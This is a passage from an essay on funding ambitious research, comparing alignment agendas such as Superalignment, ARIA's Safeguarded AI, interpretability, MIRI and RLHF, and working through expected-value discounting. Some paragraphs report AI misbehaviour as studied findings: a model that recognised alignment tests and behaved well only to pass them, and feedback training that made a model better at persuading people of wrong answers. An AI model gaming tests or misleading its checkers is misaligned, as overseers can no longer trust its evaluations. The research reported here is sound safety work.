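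Several sources suggest that research is more likely to succeed when it builds on a method that already works. One is the history of the genome project. Another is an argument by the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who asked why vaccines have been so much more successful than efforts to improve the teaching of reading. According to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, they think research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. In ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they point out that the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and that two centuries of research have built on it. The National Academies also report that survey committees may postpone high-priority science when the technology is immature. None of these is a controlled test, but they come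 from very different fields.

Another of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules is that people should be able to judge a technology's effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. This rule supports using measurable endpoints, provided they measure the benefit people want.

The evidence that having a waiting user went with success comes mainly from GAO's ten programs and Strategic Computing's three products. The Future Combat System had an eager customer and still failed badly.

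There is much less evidence for the other features. Independent cost estimates have a short record on space missions, and they predict a mission's cost rather than its scientific results. The evidence for the value of competing teams and useful partial results comes mostly from the history of the genome project, which its supporters have told more often than its critics. The case against a single powerful leader depends heavily on the Human Brain Project, and DARPA's history provides good counterexamples.

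The evidence for letting opponents rewrite the plan comes mainly from one committee, with the BRAIN Initiative as a weaker second example. Even that committee might have ended in deadlock if Gilbert had not left to start a company. Still, the idea may be the most appealing one in the comparison, and it takes very little to try.

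## How alignment research agendas have fared against their own plans

Alignment researchers have also written ambitious plans, and some are old enough to compare with what happened. To avoid picking out only the failures, this section covers five agendas for which the researchers published an aim and an outsider could check at least part of it. They are still not a random sample. Four are well known because they were ambitious or had famous backers. The fifth, learning from human preferences, is well known because it caught on, and few people remember the equally small projects of those years that led nowhere. Three of the five have target dates in 2027, so any score for them is provisional.

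### OpenAI's four-year deadline

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI started a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to do much of the remaining work. To check that this first system was safe, they intended to use other AI systems to help people judge its answers, to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to test their methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

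Sutskever and Leike also defined success, which few planners of open-ended research do. They said that solving the problem would include convincing other experts in machine learning and AI safety that it was solved.

In 2023, OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over four years. The wording left it unclear how much the team would get each year, and the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this computing power.

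Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

The team did publish some useful research. In its best-known experiment, from December 2023, a weak AI model labelled training examples for a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Despite the flawed labels, the strong model did much better than the weak one on many language tasks. The method worked less well for training a chatbot, which is closer to the real problem.

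The deadline is not until July 2027, but by December 2026 nobody had offered a solution that convinced the field. The team's intermediate goal looks much closer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a critic's point that Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. But that is mostly due to general progress in AI, and an AI that can help build better models can't necessarily make them safe.

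Superalignment's failure as a program is weak evidence about its research directions, because OpenAI apparently never provided the main resource the plan called for. OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research, and wrote that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky research for the British government, much as DARPA does for the Pentagon. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the plan for an ARIA program that now has £59 million. David Dalrymple, the program's first director, wanted mathematical proof that an AI system was safe. He thought testing could never show this, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations the system might meet.

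His proposed "gatekeeper" would work in four steps:

1. Experts, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of something such as an electricity grid, and define what counts as harm.
2. Developers train an AI system to control the grid.
3. Another AI system looks for a proof that, in every situation the model covers, the chance of harm stays below a set limit.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the operators use the controller only if the proof is valid.

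People would have to trust the mathematical model but not the AI system that found the proof, so a team of experts would audit the model.

Dalrymple promised "a compelling proof-of-concept demonstration, in at least one narrow domain", where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped to persuade governments and companies around the world to use the most powerful AI only behind such safeguards.

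ARIA has since changed all three parts of the program, which covered software tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine learning part, ARIA (2025) advertised a single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the budget, with applications due on October 1, but then cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. He thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant, but he hadn't considered cancelling the competition until a colleague suggested it.

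ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as grids and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives as one reason that developers had made dangerous AI openly available, which the agency had hoped they might not do. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

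Nora Ammann published a new plan for Safeguarded AI in May 2026, after taking over as director. She wrote that international agreement on the gatekeeper had become less likely, so the program would try to make society more resilient to AI.

Cancelling a large grant before spending it, and saying why, is good management, but the new plan will be harder to judge a failure. Ammann defines success by the end of 2027 as "credible proof points", and expects other people to build the most important applications after the program ends. Her financial threshold is roughly as high as before, since benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year add up to billions within a couple of decades, but the technical task is easier to start. A decade ago DARPA showed that mathematically verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with a crew. If ARIA succeeds in cybersecurity,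 that will show that AI can make such proofs cheaper, but not that anyone can model a power grid accurately enough to trust a proof about it.

### Reverse-engineering neural networks

A computer sets the billions of numbers in a modern neural network during training, so even the developers don't know why the network gives a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the numbers directly. Their most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a network completely.

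In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a less complete goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. This is a more cautious forecast for a similar tool, so he may have seen 2027 as a stretch.

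Amodei reported some progress. Anthropic's researchers had used a method called sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that stand for recognisable concepts, such as hesitation. They found more than 30 million of these in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so by his estimate they had found about 3% at most. In another experiment, one group hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

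Eight months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately the extracted concepts could reproduce a network's internal activity. These scores improved, but the team couldn't say what the improvement was good for. They learned more from trying practical tasks. For example, they had expected detectors built from these concepts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't.

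The team now starts with a concrete safety problem and tries the simplest method first. Its members still think complete reverse-engineering is a reasonable bet for some people, though Nanda told podcast interviewer Wiblin that the most ambitious version was probably dead.

Other researchers disagreed about what to conclude. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected to choosing research by whether it will pay off within ten years. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have passed that test. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic of the field, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

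A leading team's decision to stop is good evidence that complete reverse-engineering is much harder than people hoped, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic will reach its 2027 goal. That goal will be difficult to check even in 2027, because researchers can't tell whether a tool detects *most* of a model's problems without knowing about the ones it missed. They can plant hidden flaws in a model and count how many the tool finds, but flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to spot.

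### MIRI's mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, tried to build a mathematical foundation for alignment. In its 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked how to create an agent that would "reliably pursue the goals it is given". They believed that engineers would struggle to make a very capable system safe without a theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. They listed what such a theory was missing but set no deadline. MIRI's budget at the time was at most a few million dollars a year.

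One missing piece was a theory of logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who knows how to calculate pi but is unsure about its trillionth digit. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI found a good answer. Their algorithm sets probabilities like prices in a market, so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This was an advance in mathematics, but the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. Most of the agenda's other problems remain open.

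MIRI started a separate line of research in 2017 and soon decided to keep most of its results private by default. In December 2020 it announced that this research had "largely failed". Because most of the results were private, outsiders can't judge whether the research was bad or the problem was too hard. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, saying it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. Its remaining mathematical team left later that year.

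That explanation is mostly that MIRI's leaders expected very capable AI to arrive before the theory was ready, which does not mean that the theory was a mistake. But the agenda also became less useful because leading companies built their systems by training huge neural networks, and a theory of ideal reasoners gave their engineers little to apply. Ngo still thinks a basic science of intelligence is possible, and fears that younger researchers will give up on it without knowing what MIRI was trying to do.

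### Learning from human preferences

The most modest of the five agendas spread furthest. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to "communicate complex goals" to AI systems when nobody could write the goal down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second neural network to predict these choices, then used its predictions to train the system to score highly. One person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

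OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and other companies soon adopted it or something similar. The method had already worked on small problems and had customers waiting for it, as did some of the older programs that succeeded.

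Safety researchers still argue about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback made AI safer or mainly more useful. The 2022 results support both views. The trained models produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful ones, but their answers were more toxic than GPT-3's when users asked for toxic ones. They had become better at doing what people asked, which is a large part of alignment but not all of it.

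The training can also teach a model to please people instead of being right. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that the training made a model better at persuading people that its answers were correct, without making them more accurate. People who checked the answers under time pressure became more likely to approve wrong ones.

Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that it dealt with the simplest alignment problems so that researchers could move on to harder ones. He also argued that it had sped up AI only a little, because companies would have found another way to make chatbots useful. His critics thought it had helped make ChatGPT a success, which drew money into a race to build more powerful systems.

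Training on human feedback has probably made chatbots safer in ordinary use. Whether it has made the world safer depends on how much faster AI advanced because of it, and there is no comparison group to measure that against. Its inventors did not expect it to be enough. When Leike and Sutskever launched Superalignment, they wrote that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods based on human feedback would stop working.

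### Scores as of December 2026

| Agenda | Start and target date | Resources | Delivery | Uptake | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 2023, due July 2027 | 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, promised but reportedly not provided | No, so far | In part | Unclear |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024, due end of 2027 | £59 million | Original plan mostly dropped; new plan under way | Too early | Too early |
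| Reverse-engineering neural networks | Anthropic's goal set in 2025, due 2027 | Teams at several companies, with no public total | No for the complete version; Anthropic's goal still open | Yes, for partial methods | In part |
| MIRI's mathematics | 2014, no date | At first, a few million dollars a year at most | In part | Little | Unclear |
| Human preferences | 2017, no date | A small group at two companies | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

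The delivery scores are fairly easy to defend. The benefit scores are much harder to defend than those for the older programs, because alignment research mainly aims to prevent harm from systems more capable than today's. Astronomers can publish what they observe with a telescope, but a successful alignment method would mostly prevent accidents, and prevented accidents are hard to observe.

Tests on current models can mislead too. Nanda and his colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the measured rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. But the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition and partly suppressed it, and the rate rose to about 8%. This is one of the clearest practical benefits of interpretability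 so far, and it came from a simple method that required very little understanding of the network. The case also shows that an alignment program can appear to have succeeded completely because its test stopped working.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models might cause a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its conclusion of low risk on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of it. Anthropic lists weak points in this case, including that its models may recognise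 tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

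The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Because Anthropic had reason to prefer a favorable review, the criticism is more credible than the agreement.

If the risk is low because models have limited capability, years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that alignment research works. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's alignment methods work, and that its current models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year if the methods work and a 1% chance if they don't. After a year without a catastrophe, the person should raise the 50% estimate only to 50.2%. A safe year becomes informative only when being wrong about the methods is very dangerous. With far more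 capable models, the chances of catastrophe might be 1% and 50%, and a safe year would then raise the estimate from 50% to 66%.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR had much more access to private data for this review. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

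## Calculating a discount for an ambitious alignment agenda

Suppose a team asks for $10 million over four years to build a tool that detects when an AI model is hiding dangerous abilities. The funder would pay up to $120 million for a tool that was certain to prevent serious harm, so that is the value of full success. The team is 80% confident that it can build the tool (delivery), 80% confident that AI companies will use the tool if it is built (uptake), and 80% confident that the tool will prevent serious harm if they use it (benefit). Multiplying the three gives a 51% chance of full success, so the project is worth $61 million on average, or about six times its cost.

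A funder can check this claim by replacing the team's confidence with success rates from past programs, where those rates exist. The funder then subtracts the value of what would have happened anyway and adds the value of by-products, such as trained researchers and reusable software. The discount is how far the resulting estimate falls below $61 million.

### The chain of probabilities

The calculation multiplies five numbers and adds a sixth:

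added value = chance of delivery × chance of uptake if delivered × chance of benefit if used × value of full success × share that would not have come anyway + by-products

| Input | Figure used | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and uptake together | 67%, or 18% to 25% | Record: DARPA programs begun in 1991, or a benchmark from commercial products |
| Benefit if companies use the tool | 33% | Record: 4 of DARPA's 12 successful products from 1991 had more than the lowest impact |
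| Value of full success | $120 million | Assumed |
| Share that would not have come anyway | Half | Assumed |
| By-products | $1 million | Assumed |

The first row covers both delivery and uptake because the Potomac Institute counted products that had reached users. Multiplying its rates by a separate chance of uptake would count some failures twice.

| Chance of delivery and uptake | Chance of full success | Added value | After subtracting the $10 million cost |
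|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 22% | $14.3 million | Gain of $4.3 million |
| 25% | 8% | $6.0 million | Loss of $4.0 million |
| 18% | 6% | $4.6 million | Loss of $5.4 million |

The funder should therefore divide the team's $61 million by about 4 if it uses DARPA's rate, or by 10 to 13 if it uses the commercial benchmark. The choice also determines whether the project is worth funding, because the project breaks even at a 45% chance of delivery and uptake, which lies between the two.

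DARPA's rate is probably too high for this agenda. Nearly all of DARPA's successful products from 1991 were working prototypes when they left the agency, but many alignment agendas depend on a method that nobody has yet made work on a small problem. The commercial benchmark is only a loose parallel, but it seems a better starting point for an agenda like that.

The team's own figures imply a 64% chance of delivery and uptake, close to DARPA's 67%. So even a funder who accepts the team's figures for those two steps should discount the claim by a factor of four, because people might use the tool without much benefit and someone else might have built it anyway.

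The funder has to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, the chance that companies will use the tool if it works is higher than the chance that they will use whatever the team produces, and the funder needs the first number. AI systems might soon help with such estimates. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions like this one among the remaining challenges.

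The discount also depends on how many steps the plan is divided into. A sceptic can divide almost any plan into ten steps, give each an 80% chance of success, and conclude that the plan has an 11% chance of working. Using a few broad steps with known success rates makes it harder to exaggerate the discount by accident.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting takes a probability from similar past projects instead of from the details of the plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, after noticing that planners think about how their project will unfold and ignore how similar ones turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, turned it into a method for estimating costs. The planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far each one exceeded its budget, and raises the new estimate to match. Under British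 guidance from 2004, based on his data, railway planners were to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance.

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner describe a database of more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also produced the promised benefits. Average cost overruns ranged from 1% for solar power to 39% for railways, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power plants.

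An alignment team with a fixed grant can't overrun its budget as a railway can, so if it underestimated its costs, it would run out of money before finishing the work. If the detection tool cost 73% more than estimated, $10 million would pay for about 58% of the plan. That portion would be valuable only if partial results are useful on their own.

These figures are better evidence about budgets than about whether an idea will work, because engineers usually know that a railway can be built. The ideal reference class would be a long list of past alignment agendas, but nobody has one. Of the five agendas in the previous section, only learning from human preferences clearly delivered what its inventors planned. Even if the five had been chosen at random, one success would be statistically consistent with any true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

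### The optimizer's curse

The calculation so far treats the agenda as the only option. Funders usually choose from many, and picking the one with the highest estimate creates a bias even if every estimate is right on average. Some estimates will be too high by chance and others too low, and the top-ranked proposal is more likely to be one that was overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

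*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an AI textbook passage showing how the bias grows with the number of options. If three options are equally good, the best-looking one will on average seem better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 such options, the overestimate is about two standard deviations.

The bias shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. After a reader found a mistake in their simulation, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gave new figures for a choice between three options.

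| Gap between one option and the next, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate, as first published | Average overestimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of one standard deviation, the funder usually picks the right option but still expects too much of it. The curse therefore doesn't always lead to a bad choice, but it can lead a funder to pay for a project that only looks worth its cost.

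The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are rougher than others. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader described ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels could be wrong by up to 19 coins and range from 36 to 60. Five of those labels are above 50, so someone who picks the highest label takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

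Ambitious alignment agendas are like the nine boxes, because estimates of their value are far rougher than those for, say, a better version of a test companies already use. A funder who ranks proposals by estimated value alone will tend to rank the hardest-to-assess ones highest.

### How far to shrink an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and to move rougher estimates further. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the standard formula:

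adjusted estimate = (1 − B) × prior mean + B × claim

B = (prior spread)² ÷ ((prior spread)² + (error)²)

The prior mean is the average value of similar projects, and the prior spread is the standard deviation of their true values. The error is the standard deviation of the mistakes in the estimate. B is the share of the claim that the funder should believe.

Suppose similar agendas are worth 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a team claims its agenda is worth 10. If the claim's error has a standard deviation of 6, the weight on the claim, B, is 4 ÷ (4 + 36), or 0.1, and the adjusted estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. If the error's standard deviation is 2, B rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 5.5.

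Because the formula squares the error, better evidence can matter more than a better average project. *How much do you believe your results* illustrates this with 2,000 imaginary trials of health treatments. The error is as large as the true spread between treatments in half of the trials, and three times as large in the other half. An official should believe 50% of a result from the first group and 10% of one from the second. Even if the second group's treatments are one standard deviation better on average, the most promising treatment after this adjustment will probably come from the first group.

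People who estimate the value of research tend to be wrong by a factor, such as three or ten, rather than by a fixed amount, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to logarithms. If the prior and the error have equal spread on the log scale, a claim of 10 shrinks to about 3.2, which is halfway between 1 and 10 on that scale. This is higher than 1.9 only because the example assumes a more reliable estimate. With equal spreads on the ordinary scale, the claim would have shrunk only to 5.5. The 3.2 is a median, and the average would be somewhat higher because a few very valuable projects pull it up.

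How much an extreme claim should count depends heavily on the error a funder assigns to it. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), from the charity recommender GiveWell, used a formula worked out by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. It considered a claim whose error is as large as the claim itself. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. So a team that exaggerates without better evidence lowers the value a funder should place on its proposal. On the logarithmic scale with equal spreads, a claim of 1,000 would still be worth about 32. Using that version for every proposal would reward exaggeration, so funders should assign larger errors to wilder claims.

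Finding the right prior is the hardest part. GiveWell's example was a beer-rating site that gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. One real five-star review raised a beer's score to only 3.78, but a hundred raised it to 4.88. The site knew its average exactly but had no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred. Alignment funders have the same problem, and they don't know the average. GiveWell concluded that people can rarely make this adjustment well with an explicit calculation, and preferred to combine several kinds of evidence with judgement.

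Technology companies can estimate the prior because they run thousands of experiments on their products. Even then, *Learning Across Experiments and Time* warns that the standard formula works poorly when the experiments are too different to share one average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) offers a version that works better with extreme results and hidden selection, where someone has removed the weak results before the analyst sees the rest. Funders face hidden selection too, since the proposals that reach them have often passed earlier screening. But without data from many comparable grants, they can't use such methods properly.

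The detection tool's success rates already come from outside the proposal, so the main figure left to shrink is the $120 million value of full success. If full success for similar agendas were typically worth $30 million, and the prior and error had equal spread on a logarithmic scale, $120 million would shrink to $60 million. The project would then lose $2.3 million on average, even with DARPA's 67%. Also shrinking the final answer would apply much of the same discount twice.

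### When a few successes are worth almost everything

The formula assumes that true values follow a bell curve, in which projects far better than average hardly ever occur. Research may not fit this assumption. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses data on changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine, where a few outliers produced a large share of the gains. When gains are distributed this way, a modest measured improvement is probably luck, and the company should shrink its estimate almost to zero. But a huge measured improvement is more likely to be real than to be a huge error, so the company should hardly shrink that estimate at all.

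This weakens the discount for alignment research only if funders can tell a great agenda from one that just looks great. Suppose one agenda in a hundred is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing, so the average is 1. Reviewers call 60% of the great agendas outstanding, along with 5% of the worthless ones. An agenda they call outstanding then has an 11% chance of being great and is worth 11 units on average. Funding such agendas at a cost of 5 units each is a good investment, even though 89% of them will fail. But if reviewers call 20% of the worthless agendas outstanding instead of 5%, the average value falls to about 3 units and the investment loses money on average.

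A typical Bing experiment had 20 million users, so its error was small and well understood, whereas the error in a proposal comes from guesses and could be much larger. In the comments on *How much do you believe your results*, one reader argued that if the best projects are ten standard deviations above average, ordinary errors barely matter. The author replied that people often don't know how large their errors are, and that the errors may grow with the size of the effect. The reply fits alignment agendas better, since an agenda with an enormous claimed value usually rests on a long argument and few measurements.

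An abstract quoted in the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing* suggests testing many ideas in small experiments, rather than a few in big ones, when most gains come from rare successes that small experiments can detect.

### Paying in stages

A funder can often improve a bad bet by paying for only part of it at first. Suppose the detection tool has a 12% chance of full success, between the estimates based on DARPA's rate and the commercial benchmark. Success adds $60 million of benefit that would not have happened otherwise. Ignoring by-products, the project produces an average benefit of $7.2 million and costs $10 million, so it loses $2.8 million on average.

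Now suppose the team can spend the first $2 million testing whether its method finds hidden abilities in a small model. The method has a 30% chance of passing, and if it passes, the project has a 40% chance of full success. The overall chance of success is still 12%, but the funder pays the other $8 million only 30% of the time. The average cost falls to $4.4 million, so the project now gains $2.8 million on average.

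This assumes that every team that would eventually succeed passes the first test. If the test stopped a third of those teams while still passing 30% of projects overall, the gain would fall to $0.4 million. The project breaks even when about 61% of those teams pass. A first stage should therefore test the most doubtful part of the plan without demanding a polished result.

The funder also has to be willing to stop paying. ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition, but Congress kept funding the Webb telescope as its price rose. It helps to agree in advance on what counts as a pass, and to have someone outside the team judge the result.

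Funding in stages also has drawbacks, because frequent tests can shift researchers' effort toward demonstrations, as happened with DARPA's land vehicle. A funder can avoid much of this by testing the central idea once, early on, and then giving a long grant.

### The case against heavy discounting

Some funders argue that a low success rate is no reason to avoid ambitious research. This approach is called hits-based giving, and EA Funds described it in August 2026 when it launched a fund for work on advanced AI. It expects most grants to "yield no or modest returns" and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest.

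Hits-based giving can justify funding a project that will probably fail, if the benefit of success is large enough. At the commercial benchmark's 6% to 8% chance of success, the detection tool loses money if the benefit is $60 million and would be worth funding at $180 million. But hits-based giving isn't a reason to believe a team's estimate of that benefit. A funder who relies on rare successes is more exposed to the optimizer's curse, because the whole return depends on a few very large estimates being roughly right.

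Hits-based giving is also hard to evaluate. If one grant in 50 is a hit, a funder who makes ten grants has an 18% chance of funding at least one, and a funder who makes a hundred has an 87% chance. A small funder with no hits may still be choosing well. The predecessor of EA Funds' new fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totalling just under $35 million, which should be enough to look for hits. EA Funds believes the earlier fund did a lot of good, and writes that many organisations got their first money from it. The next step would be to estimate how many of those organisations would have found money elsewhere.

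Short deadlines are another argument against waiting for better evidence. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, a careful funder could still be running first-stage tests when the tool is needed. But a deadline also makes a slow agenda less likely to deliver in time, so it favours fast projects over ambitious ones. Staging can still be worthwhile under a deadline. If the extra test added a 20% chance of the tool arriving too late to matter, the staged project would still gain about $1.4 million on average. Staging would stop being profitable if that chance rose above 39%.

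EA Funds gives a different reason to hurry. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that people who get rich from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, and her view that the next 12 to 18 months will matter most for building organisations that can use the money. This is a good reason to make many small grants soon, since new organisations take time to grow, but a weaker reason to give a large sum to a single agenda, which may be easier to fund later.

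The most serious objection is that old success rates may be out of date. If AI systems now do much of the research, a team in 2026 may achieve in one year what would have taken a DARPA contractor five or ten years in 1991. That should raise the chance of delivery, perhaps by a lot.

It would not raise every number in the chain, though. Other teams have the same AI systems, so more of the benefit would probably come without the project. If the share that depends on the project fell from half to a quarter, the detection tool would need a 90% chance of delivery and uptake to break even, up from 45%. The models the tool has to check are also improving, so a method that works today may be obsolete by the time companies adopt it.

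### Were forecasts of alignment too low as well?

There is good evidence that people have underestimated AI research before. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

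| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
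| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take years |

Todd attributes many of his misses to two mistakes. He expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 rate, and it didn't. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

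His first mistake shows that shrinking an estimate towards a historical average makes it worse when the underlying rate has changed. Still, not every set of forecasts was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

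Todd's results apply only partly to alignment research. They mostly concern tasks whose answers people or computers can check, where AI has improved fastest. Some alignment agendas include tasks of this kind, such as proving that software meets its specification, and AI progress has already overtaken part of ARIA's plan. For such work, a funder has good reason to estimate the chance of delivery well above the old base rates.

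It is much harder to check whether a very capable model has safe goals, and a model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe. The few alignment promises that came with deadlines also provide no evidence that people were too pessimistic. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team long before the four-year deadline, though one team is very little evidence.

Uptake depends on companies and governments, which may be harder to predict than technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a well-known set of predictions about AI up to 2026 and found that most of the technical ones held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo also credits forecasters with predicting problems in alignment, but this doesn't justify a smaller discount for proposed solutions, because predicting that a problem will appear is different from predicting that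 someone will solve it.

A funder could therefore assume a much higher chance of delivery for results that a computer can check and a moderately higher one for other technical work, but keep the old rates for uptake and benefit. The size of these increases is a guess, since nobody has yet collected success rates for research done mostly by AI.

### How alignment funders choose in 2026

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, picks causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. A copy of its website on Longterm Wiki defines tractability as the "likelihood that additional resources can create meaningful progress". This combines delivery, uptake and benefit in one judgement, so a weak step is easy to overlook. Neglectedness partly covers added value, because a project is less likely to happen without the funder's money if few people are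 working on the problem.

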